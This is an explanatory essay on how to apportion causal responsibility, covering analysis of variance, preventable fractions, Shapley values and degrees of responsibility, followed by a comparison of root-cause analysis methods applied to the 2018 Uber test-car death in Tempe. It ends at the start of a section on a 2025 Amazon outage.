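Biologists who want to compare genes with environment usually ask which factor accounts for more of the variation in a whole population. The standard technique is analysis of variance. The philosopher Robert Northcott illustrates it in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) with invented heights, in centimetres, for three strains of corn and three fertilisers, with each combination equally common.

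| Strain | SuperGro | FastGro | Green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 145 | 115 | 85 | 115 |
| Normal | 140 | 110 | 80 | 110 |
| Cheap | 135 | 105 | 75 | 105 |
| Average | 140 | 110 | 80 | 110 |

To measure the effect of strain, we subtract the overall average height of 110 from each strain's average, square the differences and add them. Each strain average covers three cells, so we multiply the sum by 3, which gives 3(5² + 0² + 5²) = 150. The same calculation for fertiliser gives 3(30² + 0² + 30²) = 5,400. Fertiliser therefore accounts for about 97 percent of the variation and strain for about 3 percent.

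Lewontin objected that this procedure replaces the original question with another one. He wrote the underlying model as

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

where Y is the height of one plant and m is the average height in the population. G is the average height of plants with the same genes, and E is the average height of plants in the same environment. GE is the interaction, meaning whatever the sum of the two separate deviations fails to capture, and e is individual noise. Every term describes a departure from an average. The height itself, which was what we wanted to explain, has dropped out.

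Because the terms depend on averages, they change with the other plants in the field. The plant in the top left cell is 145 cm tall, which is 35 cm above its field's average, and the model assigns 5 of those centimetres to its strain and 30 to its fertiliser. Suppose a plant with the same genes, fertiliser and height were in a field where every plant gets SuperGro. The average there is 140 cm, so the plant would be only 5 cm above it, and all 5 would go to the strain. In a field that contains only the Expensive strain, it would be 30 cm above the average, and all 30 would go to the fertiliser.

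For this reason Lewontin called the analysis local. A factor can account for little variation either because it has little effect or because it hardly varies in the population studied, and the percentages do not distinguish these cases. He wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction instead, a table or curve showing the height each set of genes produces in each environment. When the curves of two strains cross, which strain does better depends on the environment. Such crossings are common in real organisms. Lewontin plotted Dobzhansky and Spassky's earlier data on fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, and many of the curves cross.

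They also undermine a popular reading of the percentages, in which genetic variance is the variation that would remain if the environment were the same for everyone. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had described it this way, but Lewontin showed that holding the environment constant can increase the total variation if the strains differ more than usual in the chosen environment.

Lewontin allowed one exception. If the effects add, as forces do, then changing the fertiliser adds the same number of centimetres to every strain, and an estimate of that increase will hold in other fields too. Northcott's table has this property, since replacing Green with SuperGro adds 60 cm in every row. Even so, the 97 percent would change in a field with a different mix of strains and fertilisers.

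Researchers often assume additivity because it is simple, or because they have found little interaction in their data. Lewontin objected that interaction usually looks smaller in data from a narrow range of conditions than it is over a wider range. Likewise, an engineer who has tested two settings only near their default values will usually underestimate how much they interact over a wider range.

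### Choosing the alternative

Sober suggested a way to apply analysis of variance to a single plant. As Northcott reads him, we imagine the heights the plant would have reached with other genes and fertilisers, enter them in a table, and run the analysis on that table. The population is then a set of counterfactual versions of one plant. Northcott notes that a referee instead read Sober as filling the table with actual data.

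Northcott thinks that the imagined table brings in too much. He gives the example of a farmer with an old greenhouse and an old strain, who can afford to replace only one of them. The yields are:

| | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old strain | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| New strain | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The new strain would raise her yield from 4 to 8, and the new greenhouse would raise it only to 6, so she should buy the strain. Yet the two strains have the same average yield across the greenhouses, so strain by itself accounts for none of the variation, while the greenhouse accounts for some. These shares are misleading because they depend on the 2 in the bottom right cell, which is the yield if she buys both, and she cannot afford both.

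Northcott says the analysis would advise her to buy the greenhouse. That is a little unfair, because the bottom-row averages are lower for the new greenhouse and interaction accounts for 16 of the 20 units of total variation. A competent analyst would see the interaction and refuse to rank the two factors by their averages. Even so, the zero for strain is the wrong number for her decision, and Northcott is right that she needs only three of the four cells.

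His own measure compares two of them at a time. The strength of a cause C for an effect E is

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

where C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the alternative and W is everything else, held as constant as possible. For the 145 cm plant, SuperGro instead of the average of the other two fertilisers made a difference of 145 − 100 = 45 cm. The Expensive strain instead of the average of the other two made a difference of 145 − 137.5 = 7.5 cm. If the alternative is no genes at all, genes made a difference of 145 cm, and environment made the same difference if the alternative is interstellar space.

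Northcott therefore rejects Sober's conclusion that the sciences have different notions of causal strength. He says they use the same notion but compare causes with different alternatives. In the Moriarty example, Holmes's shot has a strength of 1 if we compare it with nobody shooting, and 0 if we compare it with Watson shooting instead. Northcott concedes that philosophers would not normally assume that Watson would not shoot if Holmes didn't.

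*Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (2008), a later paper by Northcott, applies the formula to whole fields. In its example, fertiliser is the stronger cause for one pair of affordable changes, and breed is the stronger cause for another pair in the same field. Northcott grants that variation is the right thing to study when someone cares about variation itself, as a grower might if a customer wants plants of uniform height.

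Northcott's measure is well defined, but it does not divide the plant's height into shares. It assigns the full 145 cm to genes, the full 145 cm to environment, and also 145 cm to the two together. Northcott sees no paradox in this, and one would arise only if someone added the separate figures for genes and environment.

### A failure that needs both components

Suppose a system fails if and only if components A and B are both present. A is present in 90 percent of runs and B in 10 percent, independently of each other. Of 1,000 runs, we should expect 900 to have A, 100 to have B, and 90 to have both and therefore fail.

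When A is present, 10 percent of runs fail, and when it is absent, none do. When B is present, 90 percent of runs fail, and again none do when it is absent. Let F be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.0819, which divides as follows:

- **A:** 0.1² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0009, or about 1 percent.
- **B:** 0.9² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0729, or about 89 percent.
- **Interaction:** the remaining 0.0081, or about 10 percent.

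In the first two lines, the squared number is the difference the component makes to the failure rate, and the rest is the component's own variance. If A becomes the rare component and B the common one, their shares swap. If each is present in half of all runs, A, B and the interaction each get a third. If A is present in every run, its share is zero and B accounts for all the variance in failures.

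Yet in all these versions, every failure needed both A and B. The 89 percent reflects the rarity of B, just as the clustering of fires in houses with bad wiring reflected how many people kept straw. It helps predict which runs will fail, since checking for B is far more informative than checking for A, but it is not evidence that B contributed more than A to any of the 90 failures. The same caution applies when a behaviour clusters in one part of a product's traffic.

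*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes two farmers who make this mistake. Fowl develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several strains. Only one strain gets yellow shanks, so he considers the trait genetic. The other keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white. Only the birds fed yellow corn get yellow shanks, so he considers the trait environmental. They disagree because a different cause varies on each farm.

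### More than 100 percent

Kenneth Rothman, an epidemiologist, developed a model of disease that has much in common with Mackie's formula. He calls a minimal sufficient condition a sufficient cause, and each of its members a component cause. Epidemiologists often draw the set as a pie with one slice for each component. This can mislead, because the slices are not shares of the disease; if any component is missing, that set does not produce the disease.

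This suggests calculating instead how many failures removing each component would prevent. Removing A from the 1,000 runs reduces the failures from 90 to 0, and so does removing B. Each component has a preventable fraction of 100 percent, so the two fractions sum to 200 percent. The fractions stay the same if the frequencies of A and B swap. *The causal pie model* paraphrases an example of Rothman's in which household lights need a bulb, wiring, a switch, a grid and a power source. Because the lights need all five, the paper counts "500% causality" in the system.

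The fractions can overlap when they are below 100 percent too. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years:

| | No alcohol | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsmoker | 1 | 3 |
| Smoker | 4 | 12 |

If these differences are causal, people who both smoke and drink would have a rate of 3 instead of 12 if they had not smoked, so 75 percent of their cases are attributable to smoking. Without alcohol their rate would be 4, so 67 percent are attributable to alcohol. The sum is 142 percent because some cases count toward both habits. If neither habit ever prevents cancer, at least 6 of every 12 cases needed both habits and would not have occurred without either one.

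Scientists have wrongly assumed in public disputes that the shares attributed to different causes cannot add up to more than 100 percent. In the 1970s an unpublished paper by researchers at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40 percent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and replied that too little was left over for work. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, because one case of cancer can be attributable to several causes and the sum therefore has no upper limit. Their argument doesn't show that 40 percent was correct, only that subtraction could not refute it. An engineer makes the same mistake by arguing that because a prompt accounts for 80 percent of failures, the model can account for at most 20 percent.

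Redundant causes distort preventable fractions in the opposite direction. For the two merging fires, the fractions sum to 0 percent. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, warn that redundancy leads epidemiologists to underestimate the effect of an exposure and can make a true cause look harmless, even in a study without confounding or bias.

### Making the shares add up

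Dividing a bill requires shares that sum to 100 percent. Game theorists have a standard method for this, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together. To compute it, we add the components one at a time, record how much each one changes the outcome, and average each component's changes over all possible orders.

When a failure needs both A and B, they can come in two orders. Whichever comes second gets the whole failure, because nothing happens until both are present. Averaging over the two orders gives each one half. These shares do not depend on how common A and B are, because the calculation concerns one failure in which both were present.

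The method's shares sum to the total, components with interchangeable roles get equal shares, and a component that never changes the outcome gets zero. It is the only method that meets these conditions and also makes each component's shares add up when separate problems are combined. These are reasonable rules for fair division, but they don't measure how much of the failure each component caused. A is assigned half of the failure because of the rule that interchangeable components get equal shares.

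Two redundant components also get one half each, because whichever is added first produces the failure and the other adds nothing. An equal Shapley split therefore does not determine whether removing A would have prevented the failure. The shares also depend on how finely the system is divided. If A and B are both necessary and an engineer describes A as two necessary parts, each of the three components gets one third. B's share falls from a half to a third, although the system has not changed.

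Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's degree of responsibility builds on the Halpern-Pearl definition. It measures how far a component was from being a but-for cause, and does not divide a total into shares. A component's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that component.

When the failure needs both A and B, it depends on each of them, so k = 0 and each has a degree of 1. When either is enough, we have to remove B before the failure depends on A, so k = 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. Elections show the difference from Shapley values more clearly. If 11 people vote for a candidate and nobody votes against, one voter's choice becomes decisive only after five others switch, making the result 6–5. Each voter therefore has a degree of 1/6 but a Shapley value of 1/11, and the 11 degrees sum to almost 2. If the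 candidate had won 6–5, each of the six winning voters would have a degree of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/6.

The measures give these results for A and B. The variance shares are based on frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other rows are for failures in which both components were present.

| Measure | Question it answers | Failure needs both | Either is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance share | Whose presence or absence accounts for more of the variation between these runs? | A 1%, B 89% | A 89%, B 1% |
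| Preventable fraction | How many of these failures would disappear without it? | 100% each | 0% each |
| Shapley value | How should we split one total under symmetric rules? | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Degree of responsibility | How close was the outcome to depending on it? | 1 each | 1/2 each |

A report that attributes "89 percent of the failure" to component B is probably using a number from the first row to answer a question from another row.

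### Smoking and asbestos

Real cases are harder because an investigator rarely knows how the causes produced the outcome. Suppose a worker who smoked and inhaled asbestos gets lung cancer. His cancer may have needed both exposures, either one may have been enough, or only one of them may have mattered. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to divide responsibility without knowing which of these is true.

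They use lung cancer rates from a Norwegian study published in 1986. The rate was 0.12 percent with neither exposure, 0.95 percent with smoking alone, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone and 4.51 percent with both. The method needs several assumptions:

- Each factor is either present or absent, and neither one affects the other.
- There is no confounding, so people with different exposures do not differ in other ways that affect the disease, once the analysis has taken account of measured differences.
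- Neither factor ever protects anyone, an assumption called monotonicity.
- A rule says how to split responsibility for each possible mechanism.

Luo and colleagues note that the observed rates rise with each exposure, as monotonicity requires. This is weaker evidence for monotonicity than it seems, because an average can rise even if the exposure protects a few individuals. The second assumption holds by design in a randomised experiment, but nobody randomly assigned these people to smoke or work with asbestos.

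Under the simplest rule, an exposure that was the only active cause gets 100 percent. If both exposures were active causes, each gets 50 percent, whether the cancer needed both or either alone would have been enough. If the cancer would have occurred without either exposure, both get zero. Each exposure's final share is the average of these figures, weighted by the probability of each mechanism given that the worker is ill.

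The four rates do not determine those probabilities. They show only that between 66.74 and 78.94 percent of cancers in people with both exposures needed both. To see why the data leave a gap, imagine two patients, one whose cancer needed only smoking and one whose cancer needed only asbestos. Replace them with one patient whose cancer needed both exposures and one for whom either was enough. All four rates stay exactly the same. But under the simple rule, smoking's total for the first pair is 100 + 0, and for the second pair it is 50 + 50. The uncertainty cancels out, and the data therefore determine the average shares:

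- **Smoking:** (4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) / (2 × 4.51) = 51.77 percent.
- **Asbestos:** (4.51 + 0.67 − 0.95 − 0.12) / (2 × 4.51) = 45.57 percent.
- **Background:** 0.12 / 4.51 = 2.66 percent.

These are also the Shapley values. Smoking adds 0.83 percentage points if we count it first and 3.84 if we count it second, and the average is 51.77 percent of 4.51. The preventable fractions from the same data are about 85 percent for smoking and 79 percent for asbestos.

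The paper then tries other rules. A "balanced" rule assigns more to the patient's own vulnerability, and two others deliberately assign more to smoking or the workplace. When the uncertainty does not cancel under a rule, the data give only a range.

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 51.77% | 45.57% | 2.66% |
| Balanced | 32.55% | 30.07% | 37.38% |
| Smoking-oriented | 61.15–62.37% | 35.23–36.45% | 2.39% |
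| Workplace-oriented | 40.20–41.42% | 56.19–57.41% | 2.39% |

Asbestos gets more than half under the workplace-oriented rule, and smoking gets more than half under the smoking-oriented one. Which exposure counts as the main cause therefore depends on the rule, and better data would not settle it, because the ranges are barely a percentage point wide. The workplace-oriented rule gives asbestos 20 percent even for a patient whose cancer depended on smoking alone, because the exposure created a hazardous environment. That may be a defensible reason to make an employer pay, but it does not make asbestos a cause of that patient's cancer. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to experts in the relevant field.

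Sometimes the data matter more than the choice of rule. In a synthetic example, the risk from asbestos alone is raised to 4 percent and the other rates are left unchanged. Asbestos then gets the largest share under all four rules, from about 45 percent under the balanced rule to about 87 percent under the workplace-oriented one.

The results cover only two factors, and the paper describes extending them to three or more as challenging because the number of possible mechanisms grows rapidly. They also do not hold if a component sometimes protects and sometimes harms, as Northcott's new greenhouse did when the farmer changed the strain.

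## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe: root-cause analysis methods compared

On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 in which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own experimental driving system. The system was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Luo and colleagues' method can divide responsibility between two causes, but the Tempe crash had at least six candidate causes. The car's computers and cameras had recorded most of them in detail.

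The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates American transport accidents. People often use "root-cause analysis" for any of the many methods investigators have for getting from a record like this one to a cause. Four of these methods, applied to the same facts, give different explanations of the crash.

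### The last six seconds

The table shows how Uber's system classified the pedestrian and what it did.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
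| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The system predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's label changed. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of objects that were standing still or travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had also not designed the system to handle people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's operators encountered them routinely and its cars had driven this route about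 50,000 times.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second. Uber wanted to avoid violent stops for false alarms and expected the operator to take over during that second, but the system did not alert her when it began. If the permitted braking could not prevent the collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

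The Volvo's built-in emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34 percent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that controlled the system just before the crash, but the tablet's data are inconsistent with this.

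Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each test car. It cut this to one after the tablet made it easier to record events, and the cut also let Uber run more cars. A camera filmed every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a car with an operator inside.

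### Five whys

In the five whys technique, which Toyota made popular, an investigator asks why a failure happened, then asks why about the answer, and continues until about the fifth answer. The first answer largely determines the last one. Here are three chains that fit the NTSB's findings:

| | Operator | Uber's software | Volvo's braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the car hit her? | The operator did not brake | Uber's system did not brake hard | Volvo's system did not brake |
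| Why? | She was looking at her phone | It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact | It was off |
| Why? | Nobody was checking on her | It discarded earlier positions when a label changed | The two radars would have interfered |
| Why? | Uber had no proper safety management | Its designers had not required it to keep them | Uber had not moved its radars to another frequency |

A fifth question in the first column might lead to Arizona's failure to ask for a safety plan. Each column leads to a different remedy, and Uber eventually adopted all three: a safety department, software that keeps an object's earlier positions, and radars on a new frequency. An investigator who followed only one column would have missed the other two remedies.

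Alan Card, a healthcare safety researcher, raised this objection more generally in *The problem with '5 whys'* (2017). He argued that the technique makes investigators follow a single causal path and treat the most distant cause on it as the best place to intervene. In Tempe, the most distant cause in the first column has the weakest evidence. An operator who watches television will clearly miss things, but it is much less clear that an application form in Arizona would have stopped her from watching.

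Five whys can still be a reasonable way to start, particularly if the investigator runs it several times from different first answers. The result then branches and can be developed into a fault tree.

### A small fault tree

Fault trees go back to Bell Laboratories in 1962. The analyst puts the failure at the top and works down to basic events, joining them with gates. An AND gate means that all the events below it must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. A simplified tree for Tempe looks like this:

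- **The car hits the pedestrian** if all of these occur (AND):
  - **P:** she is in its path.
  - **O:** the operator does not take over in time.
  - **V:** Volvo's emergency braking does not act.
  - **Uber's system does not brake effectively**, which requires both of these (AND):
    - **R:** it recognises the danger only about a second before impact.
    - **At least one restriction blocks the braking (OR):**
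      - **D:** the one-second delay.
      - **L:** Uber's limits on emergency braking.

A cut set is a set of basic events that together guarantee the failure at the top. Minimal cut sets are Mackie's minimal sufficient conditions under another name. This tree has two:

POVRD or POVRL

Four events belong to both sets. If the tree is right, each of the four passes the but-for test, so the operator's inattention was as necessary as Volvo's disabled braking.

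D and L are different, because both were present and each was probably enough to make the braking ineffective. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 73 feet from the point of impact. Some rough arithmetic with the NTSB's figures shows what would have happened if Uber had changed its rules:

- **Without the delay, but with the limits:** Braking that built up at the permitted rate would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 mph, compared with the actual 39. Even this assumes that Uber had let the system brake to soften a collision.
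- **Without the limits, but with the delay:** Hard braking would have begun 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to do much.
- **Without either:** Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it needs about 68 feet to stop from 43 mph, so it could just have stopped short of her if the brakes had reached full force immediately. With slightly slower brakes, she might still have had time to walk clear.

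The delay and the limits therefore resemble the two merging fires. Neither passes the but-for test, but the NESS test counts both as causes.

The tree also shows what Uber lost when it took the second operator out of the car. With a second person watching, each cut set would have needed a sixth event, that person's failure to intervene. (The second operator used to record events on a laptop, so the protection was only partial.)

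Engineers often estimate the probability of each cut set by multiplying the probabilities of its events. This works only if the events are independent, and here they probably were not. Uber disabled one safeguard, cut the number of operators and neglected to supervise those who remained. Its management made several of the events more likely, but the tree does not show this shared cause unless the analyst adds it beneath them.

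### Testing each link

Peter Ladkin and colleagues at Bielefeld University developed why-because analysis in the 1990s. The analyst draws a graph of events and applies a counterfactual test to every arrow, asking whether the second event would have happened if the first had not and everything else had stayed as similar as possible. The analyst also checks whether the causes listed for each event were together sufficient for it. The method therefore combines a but-for test with something like Mackie's formula. It is the most demanding of the four methods because it requires evidence for each link.

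Good evidence links the operator's conduct to the crash. The car left a curve 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before it hit the pedestrian, and streetlights lit the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. That estimate seems cautious, because a stop from 44 mph at 0.92 g takes about 70 feet, which leaves the driver over 170 feet, or more than two and a half seconds, to notice her and react.

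Tempe police also concluded that the collision was avoidable. In their test, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet, but officers in such a test know what to look for. Visual Expert's *Death By Uber Part 2* notes that the NTSB and the police disagreed on sight distance. Both still concluded that the collision was avoidable, so the disagreement does not undermine the causal link.

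But these calculations provide strong evidence only about what would have happened if the operator had been watching the road, and she might not have been watching it even if she had left her phone at home. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop monitoring a machine that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

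The case for blaming the disabling of Volvo's automatic braking is nearly as strong. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The system began to brake only 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, but in the 17 successful cases this slowed the car enough for her to walk out of the way. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed, and it had an obvious interest in the result. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided some independent support with closed-course tests in which the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably.

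However, Uber could not simply have left the Volvo system on, because both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's own. The realistic alternative is that Uber made its post-crash changes earlier, by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands.

Uber also ran a simulation, using its software from September 2018. That version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, which prevented the collision. This is strong evidence that the old software was a cause, but it does not identify which part, because Uber had by then changed how the system tracked objects, predicted pedestrians' paths and braked.

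Causal links are harder to test the further they are from the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber checked some videos and caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, then dismissed nine and retrained nine. Regular checks would quite likely have caught the operator in the Tempe crash too, but her replacement might have had the same habit. Whether stricter rules in Arizona would have prevented the crash is mostly guesswork. Pennsylvania's testing guidance shows what such rules might have required, including measures against inattention, but officials there wrote it after the crash and partly in response to it. The NTSB acknowledges that no comprehensive study had measured how well state rules work.

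A why-because graph would include every event that passes the counterfactual test, without ranking them. It could also omit both the delay and the limits on braking, since each fails the test when the other stays in place.

### Safety constraints instead of broken parts

The car reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Uber's system followed its design throughout those last six seconds, including the second in which it suppressed braking. Methods that look for a broken part have difficulty with accidents like this, which is one reason Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in 2004. STAMP treats safety as a matter of control. People, software and institutions at different levels are supposed to enforce constraints on the system, such as "a test car must not hit a pedestrian", and an accident means that this control was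 inadequate. CAST (Causal Analysis using Systems Theory) is the procedure for applying the model to a past accident.

An analyst using CAST goes through the controllers one by one. What was each responsible for? What information did it have, and why did its actions seem reasonable at the time? For Tempe, the answers are roughly these:

- **Uber's driving system** had to keep the car away from people. In an emergency it left this to the operator for a second, without telling her.
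- **The operator** had to watch the road and the system. After 73 uneventful trips, she had little reason to expect that it would need her that night.
- **Uber's managers** had to make sure that operators were watching. They had videos that could have told them, but seldom looked.
- **Arizona's Department of Transportation** was in a position to demand a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, but it had no application process and so received no plan.
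- **The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)**, which sets federal vehicle standards, invited companies to submit safety reports. Submission was voluntary and nobody evaluated the reports. Uber submitted its first one eight months after the crash.

On this view, the most striking feature of the crash is that each controller relied on another but had poor information about whether the other was doing its job. No single component has that property, so five whys and fault trees are unlikely to reveal it.

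CAST is less useful for showing that a particular weakness made a difference. Arizona's oversight was thin, but a failure to enforce a constraint is not necessarily a but-for cause of the accident. An analyst still needs the counterfactual test to show that better oversight would have saved the pedestrian.

| Method | What it makes prominent in Tempe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Five whys | Whatever the first answer happens to name | Every cause on another chain |
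| Fault tree | The safeguards that had to fail together | Management that weakened several safeguards at once |
| Why-because analysis | Every event that passes the counterfactual test | Redundant causes, such as the delay and the limits |
| STAMP and CAST | Uber's managers, the regulators and the missing feedback | Whether better control would have prevented this crash |

### "Probable cause"

The NTSB must determine a probable cause for each accident it investigates. For Tempe, it named the operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed two further factors: the pedestrian's crossing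 outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of the testing.

The order of the causes is hard to derive from the evidence, and the NTSB could have put Uber first without changing any of its 19 findings. If the probable cause is the last thing that went wrong, Uber's system is a better candidate than the operator, because she looked down 6 seconds before the impact and the system suppressed braking in the final 1.2 seconds. She broke Uber's rule against phones, and people tend to select rule-breakers as causes, but the pedestrian was also breaking Arizona law. If the probable cause is the condition that made the accident most likely, the best candidate may be Uber's decision to rely on one unsupervised person for a task that the NTSB itself said people do very badly.

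The probable-cause statement does not name the software that failed to recognise the pedestrian or the Volvo's disabled automatic braking, though "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures" presumably covers both. It also omits NHTSA, even though the board directed two of its six recommendations to the agency. The central reservation where the pedestrian began to cross had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, next to signs forbidding people to cross. The NTSB describes the path, which the city replaced with rocks after the crash, but treats it as part of the causal field.

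Trade publications read the same NTSB findings in opposite ways. FenderBender's *Uber driver found responsible for fatal crash* (2019) called the operator the "main cause". ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* called Uber's safety culture the "major culprit" and the operator's failure only the "immediate cause". The board's position was more complex than either headline. It approved the probable cause 3–0, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported, while its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

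The board sent its six recommendations to Uber, Arizona, NHTSA and the association of state motor vehicle administrators. It mostly asked for safety plans and for someone to review them, and it did not tell operators to pay attention. The recommendations therefore address something quite different from the probable cause, and a reader who used the probable cause as a guide to prevention would start in the wrong place.

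### Does an investigation need a root cause?

In *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), the physician Mohammad Farhad Peerally and colleagues criticise root-cause analysis in hospitals. They object to the name because the singular "root cause" encourages investigators to look for one cause, or a few, when accidents usually have many that interact. They also describe poor investigations, reports that reflect the interests of the organisation under investigation, and remedies too weak to prevent a recurrence. They complain too that hospitals investigate incidents one at a time, and so can miss patterns across many incidents.

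Some of this applies to Tempe. Uber had 18 confirmed cases of operators using their phones in less than a year, and it treated each as an individual failure, retraining or dismissing the operator. Partway through the same period, it removed the second person from its cars.

Defenders of root-cause analysis reply that causes go back indefinitely, so an investigator who refuses to stop tracing them will never recommend anything. They consider it sensible to stop at a cause that somebody can change. In 2015 the US National Patient Safety Foundation proposed renaming the method RCA², for "root cause analysis and actions", and asked hospitals to favour strong remedies such as redesigned equipment over weak ones such as more training.

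This is a good reason to stop tracing causes, but the causes investigators can act on depend on who they are. Uber could rewrite its software, Arizona could require a safety plan, and a prosecutor could charge a person, so each could stop at a different cause without making a mistake.

### Whether investigators agree

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to the Tempe crash, including fault trees and CAST. They compared how much of the system each method covers, from equipment up to government, how many of seven principles of accident causation it captures, and how well it meets methodological and practical criteria. Only CAST and AcciMap, a diagram that arranges contributing factors by level, covered every level of the system. AcciMap captured six of the seven principles, more than any other method, and they recommended it for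 road accidents.

The comparison somewhat favoured AcciMap, since its creator, Jens Rasmussen, also devised the seven principles. The researchers based the practical ratings on their own judgement after using the methods. Their comparison shows that different methods direct attention to different parts of the same crash. It does not measure whether two analysts using the same method would name the same causes. Stanton and colleagues worry that they might not when using fault trees or AcciMap, which have no standard list of factors to choose from.

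Better evidence on agreement comes from medicine. In 2001 the American physicians Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study in which 14 trained doctors made 383 reviews of 111 hospital deaths. The doctors judged whether better care would have prevented each death, which is a but-for question. Their agreement was poor, with a reliability of 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When one doctor considered a death probably or definitely preventable, there was a 16 percent chance that the next reviewer agreed and an 18 percent chance that the next reviewer considered it definitely not preventable.

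Hospital deaths are harder to judge than the Tempe crash, because very sick patients may die whatever their doctors do, and no log records the outcome of a different treatment. Analysts would probably agree closely on the timeline in Tempe, and fairly well on whether an attentive operator could have stopped in time. The study gives more reason for caution about distant counterfactuals, such as what Arizona's regulators might have prevented. One expert's confident opinion on such questions is weak evidence, so investigators should collect several experts' opinions independently before those experts discuss the case.

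### Who answered for it in court

In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB published its findings, Arizona prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable for the crash. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

These decisions do not establish that the operator caused the death and Uber did not. Prosecutors need more than a cause to convict a company of a crime, so declining to charge Uber does not show that its software, staffing and supervision made no difference. The operator's plea does not settle whether she caused the death either. Negligent homicide requires proof that the defendant caused someone to die, while endangerment in Arizona requires only that she recklessly exposed another person to a substantial risk of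 imminent death or injury, so she would have been guilty of endangerment even if the car had braked in time.

The NTSB produced the most thorough causal analysis of the crash, but it does not assign fault or legal liability, and federal law bars its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

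## The Amazon Cost Explorer outage of December 2025: user error or AI error

The NTSB published the evidence behind its Tempe findings, so outsiders can check its reasoning. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem of the Cost Explorer outage but has made only short public statements. Most of the other details come from employees who spoke anonymously.

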